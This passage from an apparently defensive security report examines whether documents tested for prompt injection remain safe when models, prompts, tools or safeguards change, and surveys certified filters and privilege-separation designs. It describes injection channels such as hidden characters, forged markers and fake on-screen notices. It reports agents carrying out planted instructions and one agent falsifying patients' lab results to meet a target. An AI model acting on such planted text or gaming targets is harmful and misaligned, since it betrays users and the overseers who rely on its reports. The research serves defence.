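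The paper discusses attackers who know about the small model but does not test such attacks. It argues that these attackers would struggle to optimise a prompt against both models at once, because the models split text into different tokens. This argument applies only to attacks that search token by token, and encoded text that the small model can't read could pass without such a search. Draft models are also much faster than their targets, which makes them the kind of filter that Theorem 1 covers.

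The small model's drafts don't depend on the target model, so a developer can keep the same verdict when the target changes, but that verdict won't reflect anything the new target does differently. The drafts are also only written answers, so testing a document meant for an agent would require giving the small model copies of the agent's tools. Even then, the small model might not use them well enough to carry out an attack that the real agent could.

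A larger draft model would match the target more closely but take more compute to run. At the extreme, the target writes the full answer and the guard judges it. In the same experiments, detecting an attack this way took more than 334 seconds on Qwen1.5-72B, while the draft models needed between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds across all targets. The slower method tests the model that will actually read the text, but the result applies only to that model.

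## What happens to checked documents when the model changes

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out on May 28, 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Opus 5, followed on July 24. A company that had tested its whole archive on Opus 4.8 had eight weeks before its results described an outdated model. Whether it could still rely on those results depends on how often a text that has no effect on one version affects the next. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that keep the texts the same and change only the model.

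### Old attacks on newer models

After the Arena contest, Dziemian and colleagues also replayed the 2,679 successful injections on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been included. The injections worked 16 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The comparison favours the newer model, because participants wrote some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But the collection has at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 were written against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on that model, excluding them would leave it with an attack success rate of about 36 percent, compared with at most 19 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real.

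Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, found a similar trend for jailbreaks. They applied 11 published methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on four Llama and eight GPT models. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original question. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models in the same family.

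Because the attack methods are public, developers may have trained newer models to resist them. If so, the results may be weak evidence of how those models handle unpublished attacks. This matters less for an archive of old documents, since any attacks in it are old too.

Attacks also sometimes had low success rates on small models because the models couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks and gave incoherent answers. A company that moves from a small model to a larger one loses this accidental protection.

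### Upgrades that made attacks easier

OpenAI tests its models on known injections that arrive through connectors, which link a model to other services. According to VentureBeat, the robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for its successor, GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. OpenAI published only this score for each model, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

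*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that type commands into a computer's terminal by planting instructions in files, settings and terminal output they would come across during 40 ordinary tasks. A language model judged whether each attack had influenced the agent, and a program separately checked for concrete traces, such as stolen files or changed passwords. The table shows how often each check recorded a successful attack.

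| Model | Language model judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% |

GPT-5 was more vulnerable to planted instructions than its smaller variant and its successor. It often treated a planted instruction as a step the user's task required, and carried it out along with the task. It completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result would usually have noticed nothing.

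The size of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 depends on the scoring. The judge recorded about half as many successful attacks against GPT-5.4, but the program recorded only a quarter fewer. In a comparison with human labels, the judge tended to miss successful attacks, so the smaller improvement may be closer to the truth. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by both methods, but the two models faced different sets of attacks, which could explain part of the gap.

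The robustness of Anthropic's models fell and then rose. Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability tests, but Anthropic found it somewhat less robust in several agent settings, including against prompt injection. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic had removed some of the relevant training because it made the model less honest. If this guess is right, Anthropic weakened one protection while fixing another problem.

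Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a Gray Swan test in which the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent on Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent on Opus 5.

Newer agents are not consistently better at following rules either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents under pressure to meet a performance target. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify.

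The current version of the benchmark compares old and new models from nine product families. The rate of serious violations fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 percent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3 to 21.2 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. These results are evidence against assuming that a new version is safer in general. They don't show how it will respond to a malicious document, because the benchmark measures rule-breaking on material with no injected instructions.

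### Newly active documents

An upgrade can make an archive less safe even when it lowers the attack success rate. Suppose a company tests 10,000 documents on its old model, which acts on 100 of them. The company removes those 100 and approves the other 9,900. It then tests a new model on the original 10,000, and the new model acts on only 50. If any of those 50 are among the approved documents, the archive now contains documents that the company's model acts on, whereas it contained none before the upgrade.

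| | Inert for the new model | Active for the new model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert for the old model (approved) | 9,880 | 20 | 9,900 |
| Active for the old model (removed) | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 9,950 | 50 | 10,000 |

The rate has halved, from 1 to 0.5 percent, but the approved archive has gone from no active documents to 20. These 20 are newly active, meaning that they were inert for the old model. The new model ignores 70 documents that the old one acted on, but this doesn't help the company, because it had already removed them.

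The two success rates alone can't reveal this number. They are compatible with anything from 0 newly active documents, if all 50 were among the 100 that the company removed, to 50, if none were. The missing information is the transfer rate from the new model to the old one, which is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, in this example:

Newly active = (active for the new model) × (1 − T(new → old)) = 50 × (1 − 0.6) = 20

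The same thing happens with real models. In Korgul and colleagues' web-agent benchmark, switching from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 would have cut the attack success rate from 43 to 13 percent, but 9 of the 357 attacks that DeepSeek-R1 resisted would have started to work. These models come from different companies, and two versions from the same company may have more in common.

The Arena replay can't show how common such cases are. About 430 of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, but the success rates don't show how many of those had failed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The replay also used only successful attacks, so it gives no information about texts that have never worked as attacks on any model, which should make up most of an approved archive.

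Chance can also make a document look newly active. If a document affects both models in one reading out of ten, a tester who runs it once on each has a 9 percent chance of seeing it fail on the old model and succeed on the new one, even though it is equally dangerous to both.

### Can anyone predict which documents will change?

An upgrade would cost less to check if a tester could pick out the documents whose effect was likely to change. Nobody seems to have studied this for injections, but Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied it for ordinary questions. They define a negative flip as a question that the old model answers correctly and the new model gets wrong. The rate is

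Negative flip rate = Pr(new model wrong | old model right)

The equivalent for documents is the probability that a document inert for the old model is active for the new one. In the invented example, this is 20 ÷ 9,900, or 0.2 percent.

Sheng and Lu examined six upgrades of small open models, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. All six raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but each also introduced new mistakes. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of short programming problems, the new model in each of the five main upgrades failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old model had solved. The old and new models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause these new mistakes.

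They then tried to predict the flips. Some signals, such as a model's confidence in its answer, came from a single model. Others compared the two versions, for example by measuring how much less probable the old model's answer had become under the new model. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons helped most often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task or every upgrade, and combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one.

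Most of these signals would be of little use for checking documents even if they were more reliable. To compute the new model's confidence or compare the two versions, a tester has to run the new model on the document, and can then observe directly what it does.

The old model's confidence is the exception, because a tester can record it before the upgrade. On one multiple-choice benchmark, it predicted flips fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84 across the five main upgrades. On HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to guessing. An agent's response to a document is more like a program than a multiple-choice answer, since it can go wrong at any step. If the pattern carries over to injections, a tester could not expect to find the newly active documents by checking those the old model was unsure about. This is untested, and all the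 models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### One model name, several readers

The system that reads a company's documents can change even if the company keeps the same model. The provider may change the safeguards around the model without changing its name, as Anthropic seems to have done when it disabled its test string.

Anthropic tested the safeguards in its browser extension with an automated attacker that made 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0 percent of attempts without safeguards, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards, and 1.4 percent with improved ones. Without safeguards, the rate was 13.8 percent for both Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. In this test, improving the safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate more than moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 did.

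The result also depends on the surface, the kind of environment an agent works in. The system card for Opus 4.8 reports tests on tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. VentureBeat gives the card's figures for two of these, as the share of single attempts that succeeded with reasoning on.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |

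Without safeguards, the browser was more than four times as dangerous a surface as coding, but with safeguards, coding was more dangerous. An automated tool attacked the coding agent, while professional testers attacked the browser agent, so the surface may not explain the whole difference. According to VentureBeat, customers who use the model through Anthropic's developer interface don't get these safeguards. The 0.5 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to a browser agent that they build themselves.

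The contrast was even sharper for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against it in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

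In all these tests the attackers could adapt to the model, so the rates measure how hard the model is to attack rather than how it would respond to a particular document. They still show that results on one surface don't reliably predict results on another.

Whether an attack works also depends on the program that runs the agent. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 pairs of a task and an attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that gives the model a bare command line. They replayed these with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding products that give the model structured tools instead. The attack worked again in 102 of the pairs, or 22 percent.

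Some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second run in the original program too, so the change of program may not explain the whole drop. The experiment also did not replay the combinations that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent, so it can't show how many of those would have succeeded in the other two products.

Even a spending limit can affect a model's attack success rate. According to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of all 19 models in INFUSE, 3.2 percent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. If a company raised the limit, the agent might reach instructions it had never got to before.

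The tools available to a model can also differ under a single name. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of hosted models, lists two versions. Version 1 runs on Anthropic's servers and can execute code. Version 2 runs on Microsoft's servers and can search the web. It can't execute code yet, but Microsoft plans to add that. In Graves's experiments with invisible characters, giving models a code tool made them follow hidden instructions much more often. A document with such characters could therefore pass a test on version 2, and the model could start following its hidden instructions once Microsoft adds the tool.

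Switching reasoning on or off has no consistent effect. In the Arena replay, attacks on Kimi K2 worked 30 percent of the time with reasoning and 35 percent without it. Its developer, Moonshot, trained the reasoning version separately, which may explain the gap. In the browser test, with safeguards in place, 0.5 percent of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded when reasoning was on and none when it was off. With ten attempts in each of 129 environments, that is a difference of only about six attempts. Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice an attack, but it also helped Qwen3-8B interpret forged markers, so a tester can't assume either setting is safer.

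### The same jailbreak under different system prompts

A developer may change the system prompt more often than anything else. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the developer interface with no system prompt. Prompts unrelated to safety can also have large effects. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks for seven older open models with no system prompt, then ran them under system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or outgoing.

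One type of jailbreak succeeded on Llama-2-7B for 1 of 50 harmful requests without a system prompt and for 29 of 50 when the system prompt described a conscientious character. Another type's success rate fell from 54 percent to 2 percent on Llama-3.1-8B when the model was given one of the personalities. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these differences. None of the personalities made a model answer a harmful request that came without a jailbreak.

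The system prompt can determine whether an upgrade looks like an improvement. The table shows how often one type of jailbreak succeeded on two successive Llama models.

| Personality in the system prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% |
| Open to experience | 84% | 82% |
| Conscientious | 76% | 86% |
| Extraverted | 80% | 38% |
| Agreeable | 72% | 52% |
| Neurotic | 72% | 72% |

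A tester who used no system prompt would have concluded that the upgrade made no difference. With the extraverted character, the new model was much safer. With the conscientious one, it may have been slightly less safe, but that 10-point difference is only five requests and could be chance. The method also adapts its jailbreaks to each model, so the two columns may not represent the same texts.

No personality prompt was safe or unsafe in general. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious prompt raised one attack's success rate by 56 points, raised another's by 4, and had no effect on a third. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts shared online, this time on Llama-2-13B. Without a system prompt, the attack succeeded 14 percent of the time. A philosophy tutor prompt raised that rate by 50 points, while one for a software performance engineer lowered it by 10.

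Rewording a prompt while keeping its meaning had a smaller but not negligible effect. On the same model, the attack succeeded 6 percent of the time with the original description of an agreeable character and an average of 18.4 percent of the time with ten paraphrases of it.

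## Guarantees that hold whichever model reads

If a company had a safety guarantee that didn't depend on the model, it would not have to retest its documents after every model upgrade. The text alone can't provide that guarantee, because every text is unsafe for some possible model to read. The guarantee has to come from a part of the system that stays the same when the model changes, such as a filter in front of the model or a limit on what the model may do.

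### Filters with a certificate

Impossibility theorems rule out a fast filter that works for every model, but a filter can still have a narrower guarantee. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a procedure called erase-and-check. Its simplest version defends against attackers who append a string to a harmful request:

1. Choose d, the largest number of tokens to erase.
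2. Run an ordinary safety filter on the whole prompt.
3. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these d + 1 versions.

Suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker appends a string α of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the procedure flags the longer prompt too, whatever α contains. For any set of harmful requests,

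Share of P + α that erase-and-check flags ≥ share of P that the filter flags

A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92 percent of 520 harmful requests, and a smaller classifier trained for the task flagged all 120 in its test set. These figures are also the certified rates, which can be measured without running an attack. A filter that blocks everything would have a certified rate of 100 percent, so accuracy on safe prompts also matters. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version accepted 97 percent of safe prompts.

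The certificate holds for any model behind the filter only because it concerns the filter's verdict, not the model's behaviour. It covers requests that the filter already recognises and attacks that only add tokens to them. Rewording or encoding the request changes P itself. The certificate would therefore not cover the indirect requests in Karne's experiment, which guards often missed and models often answered.

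Kumar and colleagues don't certify against the opposite error, in which an attacker gets a safe prompt flagged, because users have no reason to sabotage their own prompts. But anyone who can add a line to a shared document might be able to get it blocked.

The procedure also takes more computation on longer texts. If the attacker can insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a document of 1,000 tokens, the filter has to check about 20,000 versions. If the attacker can scatter six tokens through the document, it has to check about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Even on the short prompts in the experiments, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

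### Random changes and a majority vote

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's answer to an input with its combined answers to many randomly altered copies of that input. In image recognition, adding random noise to the pixels makes it possible to prove that small enough changes to the image will not alter the result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the proof does not carry over directly to text because tokens are separate symbols, not points on a continuous scale.

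SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, instead changes a fixed share of the characters in each of several copies of the prompt, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority. Its original certificate assumed that an attack string always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that the attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, with no abrupt drop to zero.

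They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. The probability that a single copy resists the attack is then at least

(1 − ε) × Pr(at least k of the changed characters are in the attack string)

In one example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character attack string, and each of ten copies of the prompt has 24 characters changed at random. On Llama 2, the attack's estimated success rate falls below 5 percent once six characters of the string have changed. At least six of the 24 changes fall in the string about 98 percent of the time, so the attack fails on each copy with a probability of about 0.93 or more, and it almost always fails on a majority of the ten.

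The 5 percent figure comes from measurements of one attack method on Llama 2, so a developer who switches to another model has to measure it again. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that it would take more changes to disable readable jailbreaks than strings found by automated search. An instruction in plain English would probably still work with a few typos. Unlike erase-and-check's certificate, this one concerns the model's behaviour, so it holds only for the model on which someone has tested the assumption.

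### Deleting characters

Deleting invisible characters gives a guarantee about behaviour that holds for every model. Suppose a cleaning program C deletes all zero-width characters and Unicode Tags. If two documents x and x′ differ only in those characters, then C(x) = C(x′), so for every reader R

p(C(x), R) = p(C(x′), R)

A model can't decode characters it never receives, however capable it is. The developer only has to make sure that no uncleaned version of the text reaches the model. An agent that can open the original file can bypass the cleaner.

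Cleaning a text protects against one channel of attack at a time. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) distinguishes sanitising a web page, which removes text that the page's styling hides, from normalising its characters, which removes zero-width characters and lookalike letters. Neither step removes a visible instruction in plain English or Base64. Splitting forged chat markers into ordinary tokens removes the reserved token, but the text can still imitate a new turn. Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. For example, one of the two characters in Graves's zero-width code is part of normal Persian spelling.

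A developer could have a model paraphrase each document to try to remove any instructions, but the benefit would still depend on which model reads the paraphrase. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), which tested paraphrasing among other defences, warns that a defence that halves attack success on Claude Haiku may not help Llama 3.1 8B.

### Letting only a few answers through

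A stricter approach keeps the document away from any model that can act. A quarantined model without tools reads the document and passes a short answer to a second model that has tools. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, limit these answers to numbers, yes or no, and items from a fixed list.

Suppose there are k possible answers. Let P(h | x) be the probability that the quarantined model gives answer h after reading document x, and let p(h, R) be the probability that the second model, R, misbehaves after receiving h. Then

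Pr(misbehaviour | x) = Σ P(h | x) × p(h, R) ≤ the largest p(h, R)

The bound holds for every document and every quarantined model, even a model that obeys the attacker completely. A tester needs to examine only k answers, rather than an unlimited number of documents. Replacing the quarantined model requires no new tests of this kind, although replacing R does.

Suppose a company uses this method to pay invoices. The quarantined model can return either "not an invoice" or one of 40 approved suppliers with a whole number of euros from 1 to 5,000. That makes 40 × 5,000 + 1 = 200,001 possible answers. An ordinary program then schedules a payment to the supplier's bank account on file, so the company doesn't need a second model. Hidden text that asks for the customer list can't obtain it, because none of the 200,001 answers can express that request.

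The text could still make the model report €4,900 for an invoice of €490, name the wrong supplier or reject a genuine invoice. Examining the answers in advance shows what each payment would do, but not whether the amount is correct. One document can cost the company at most €5,000, but a hundred malicious invoices could cost it €500,000. The company could catch many false amounts by comparing each invoice with the original order.

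The number of possible answers has to stay small. Twenty fields that each hold one letter allow 26²⁰ (about 2 × 10²⁸) combinations and can spell out a short command. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason, but they also argue that an integer can't contain an instruction. That is true only if the integer has an upper limit, since a large enough number can encode any text and a capable model might decode it.

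The method was tested on three agents. The shopping agent, for example, received each customer review as two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, so a review could have only 121 possible values.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
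| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The bug-fixing agent did worse because it received a category and a list of suspicious lines of code instead of the user's bug description. A malicious bug report could still send it to the wrong lines, and Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent such deception.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Many tasks, such as emailing someone a summary, require an agent to pass on free text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents so that untrusted text can't trigger harmful actions of an attacker's choosing, though each leaves the attacker some influence.

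| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice through the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Make a document misreport itself |
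| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted text only as named variables | Change the values of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program before reading any data | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

One example of map-reduce is an agent that finds invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model answers yes or no to whether each file is an invoice, so a malicious file can only get itself included, as a real invoice would be. This limit holds only if the model that writes the email doesn't read the files, because otherwise instructions in them would reach a model that can send messages.

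Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM pattern with rules about where data may go, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the total on an invoice to the accounting department.

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program that opens the invoice, extracts the total and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls a quarantined model to extract the total and stores the result in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
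3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's policies and blocks any call that breaks them.

An instruction in the invoice can change the total, but it can't add a step that sends out the customer list. If the program took the recipient's address from the invoice, a policy could block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

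### Labels and what they cost

Security engineers call this kind of record-keeping information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues used it to build an agent called FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). FIDES gives each piece of data one label for trust and another for secrecy. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

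A typical policy permits an action only if the decision to take it is "based exclusively on inputs from trusted sources" (*Flowsh*, 2026). A second policy lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. By itself, this second policy doesn't stop an injection from causing an action, but it limits the secrets the action can reveal.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, both using GPT-4o. The ordinary agent had 152 successful attacks against it without policies, but neither agent had any with policies, after the researchers discounted cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

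| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent loses so much because a single untrusted message makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES stores such messages in variables, which keeps the conversation trusted but is harder for the model to work with. Switching to the stronger model o1 raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41 to 68 percent, while the policies provided its security.

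CaMeL has similar drawbacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands reran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). With policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but when there was no attack it completed only 37.5 percent of tasks with both GPT-5.2 and the open model MiMo-v2.5, compared with 66.7 and 70.8 percent respectively with policies off. These figures are imprecise because there were so few tasks, but the drop is large.

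In a larger test, *CapLite* (2026) found that 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences against newly written attacks. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5 percent, but completed only 27.5 percent of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any output.

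### Gaps in the guarantee

Some weaknesses come from mistakes in tracking the labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program changes it under a secret condition. If the program skips the change, the variable stays public, even though its unchanged value can reveal the secret. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string could make it trusted. This second flaw matters more for injections.

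To rule out such mistakes, they designed a programming language for agents and proved its central property in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Roughly, for any two untrusted documents x and x′,

Pr(trusted results | x) = Pr(trusted results | x′)

so an untrusted document can't influence anything that the policies reserve for trusted data. It can still affect whether the program finishes. The theorem holds for any model, even one that the attacker controls, but developers still have to label their data correctly and put checks on the right tools.

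The equation also makes some legitimate tasks impossible. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill according to a text file, the file has to influence the payment. The language therefore lets a program declare an untrusted value trusted, but the model has to decide this before it reads the file. With this option, attacks on an agent written in the language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, both times because the attacker had replaced the contents of the payment file. Without the option, the agent blocked that attack, but its task completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75 to 62.5 percent. CaMeL's developers had found the same attack in their own evaluation and placed it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

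An agent that works through a computer screen has a harder problem, because its plan depends on what appears there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a plan in advance that covers many possible screens. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

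Text on the screen can't add a step to such a plan, but it can determine which branch the agent takes. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Limiting the number of possible answers doesn't help much. A click is only a pair of bounded numbers, but its effect depends on what the attacker has put at that point on the screen, so nobody can examine the outcomes in advance.

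### Certifying the update

Instead of certifying the text or restricting the agent, a developer could try to prove that an update preserves the old model's good behaviour. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call an updating method δ-safe if, whatever new data it trains on,

Average of φ(updated weights, x, y) ≤ δ

where φ measures the error on an input x with correct answer y, and the average is over the kind of data on which the old model was tested. For injections, φ could be 1 if the model acts on a document against the user's wishes and 0 otherwise.

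The method looks for a safe region around the current weights, usually by giving every weight a lower and upper limit. It then computes a bound on the worst error that any combination of weights within these limits could produce. If the bound is low enough, developers can train the model however they like, as long as they move any weight that leaves the region back to the nearest limit.

The average has to be estimated from a sample, which requires a safety margin. For an error between 0 and 1, N test cases and a permitted chance β that the certificate is wrong,

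Bound measured on the sample ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

With 1,000 test cases and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error of 5 percent requires a measured bound of at most 1.1 percent. To certify an error of one in a thousand with this formula, a developer would need about 1.5 million test cases, even if the measured bound were zero.

The test cases must also be independent samples from the same distribution as the future inputs. That assumption may be reasonable for a company's ordinary invoices, but attackers choose their documents deliberately. The guarantee covers only changes to the weights of one network, not a replacement with a different architecture, a new tokenizer or an extra tool.

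The bounds also become looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for small image classifiers and for text classifiers built on language models. This is still far from certifying an agent that writes text and uses tools. Because the guarantee is an average, an error limit of 0.5 percent would allow the updated model to act on 50 documents in an archive of 10,000, and the guarantee would not identify which ones.

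## Which checks to repeat, and when

Companies keep many texts that their AI systems read repeatedly, such as approved documents, agent skills, tool descriptions and retrieval collections (stores of text that an assistant searches for answers). When part of the system changes, a company has to work out which earlier test results still hold. It can do this only if the testers recorded what they tested.

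### What to record

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hash of the text | An edited text needs a new verdict |
| Software that extracted the text | Models follow more injections in plain text than in HTML |
| Model version and date | Providers can change a service without renaming the model |
| Tokenizer settings and chat template | One setting cut an attack's success rate on Llama-3.1 from 98 to 40 percent |
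| System prompt and reasoning setting | Either can decide whether an attack works |
| Tools and permissions | They limit what the model can do with an instruction |
| User requests in the test | An email may justify a reply under one request but not under another |
| Number of runs, and how many were active | A verdict without them has no error rate |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any edit to the file almost certainly changes it. OpenClaw, which makes an AI agent and runs the skill directory ClawHub, computes one hash for each skill's whole bundle of files. It packs the files with fixed compression settings and timestamps, so the same contents always give the same hash. The hash does not cover anything a skill downloads later, so if a skill tells the agent to fetch rules from a website, the website's owner can change those rules without changing the hash.

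Customers of a hosted model often can't see the tokenizer or the exact version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, had this problem when they tested Claude models through Anthropic's website, so they recorded the visible model name and the time of each run. The time matters because the service can change while the model name stays the same. They cite a 2025 incident in which routing errors affected up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

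### Which change calls for which check

A check of the text itself, such as a search for invisible characters or a confirmation of who wrote a file, gives the same result whichever model reads the text. A behavioural result, such as "this assistant ignored the document in 20 runs", applies only to the assistant that was tested. Limits on permissions don't depend on the model, but a new tool can make it possible to bypass them.

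| What changed | What to repeat | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The text, or anything it loads | Every check on that text | Limits on permissions |
| Model version or fine-tuning | Behavioural runs | Textual checks, limits on permissions |
| Tokenizer, chat template or file converter | Behavioural runs and searches for forged markers | Confirmation of the author, limits on permissions |
| System prompt or reasoning setting | Behavioural runs | Textual checks, limits on permissions |
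| Tools or permissions | Review of the limits, then behavioural runs | Textual checks |
| Retrieval ranking or collection | Checks on new texts, then runs with typical search results | Textual checks on unchanged texts |
| Scanner, or the model inside it | The scanner's verdicts | Behavioural runs on the real reader |
| Nothing known, on a hosted service | A small set of test cases, on a schedule | Other results, until a test case changes |

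Searching for forged markers is a textual check, but it needs a new list of markers when the chat template changes. A document that passed the old search still contains none of the old markers, but the new model may respond to others.

Several authors recommend similar triggers for repeating checks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of test cases after a change to the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking, or a major update to the documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event and testing updates to the retrieval index for poisoned texts and permission errors. For changes that a provider doesn't announce, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests keeping the same model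 version where the provider allows it and using "canary" cases, whose answers reveal a shift in the model's behaviour.

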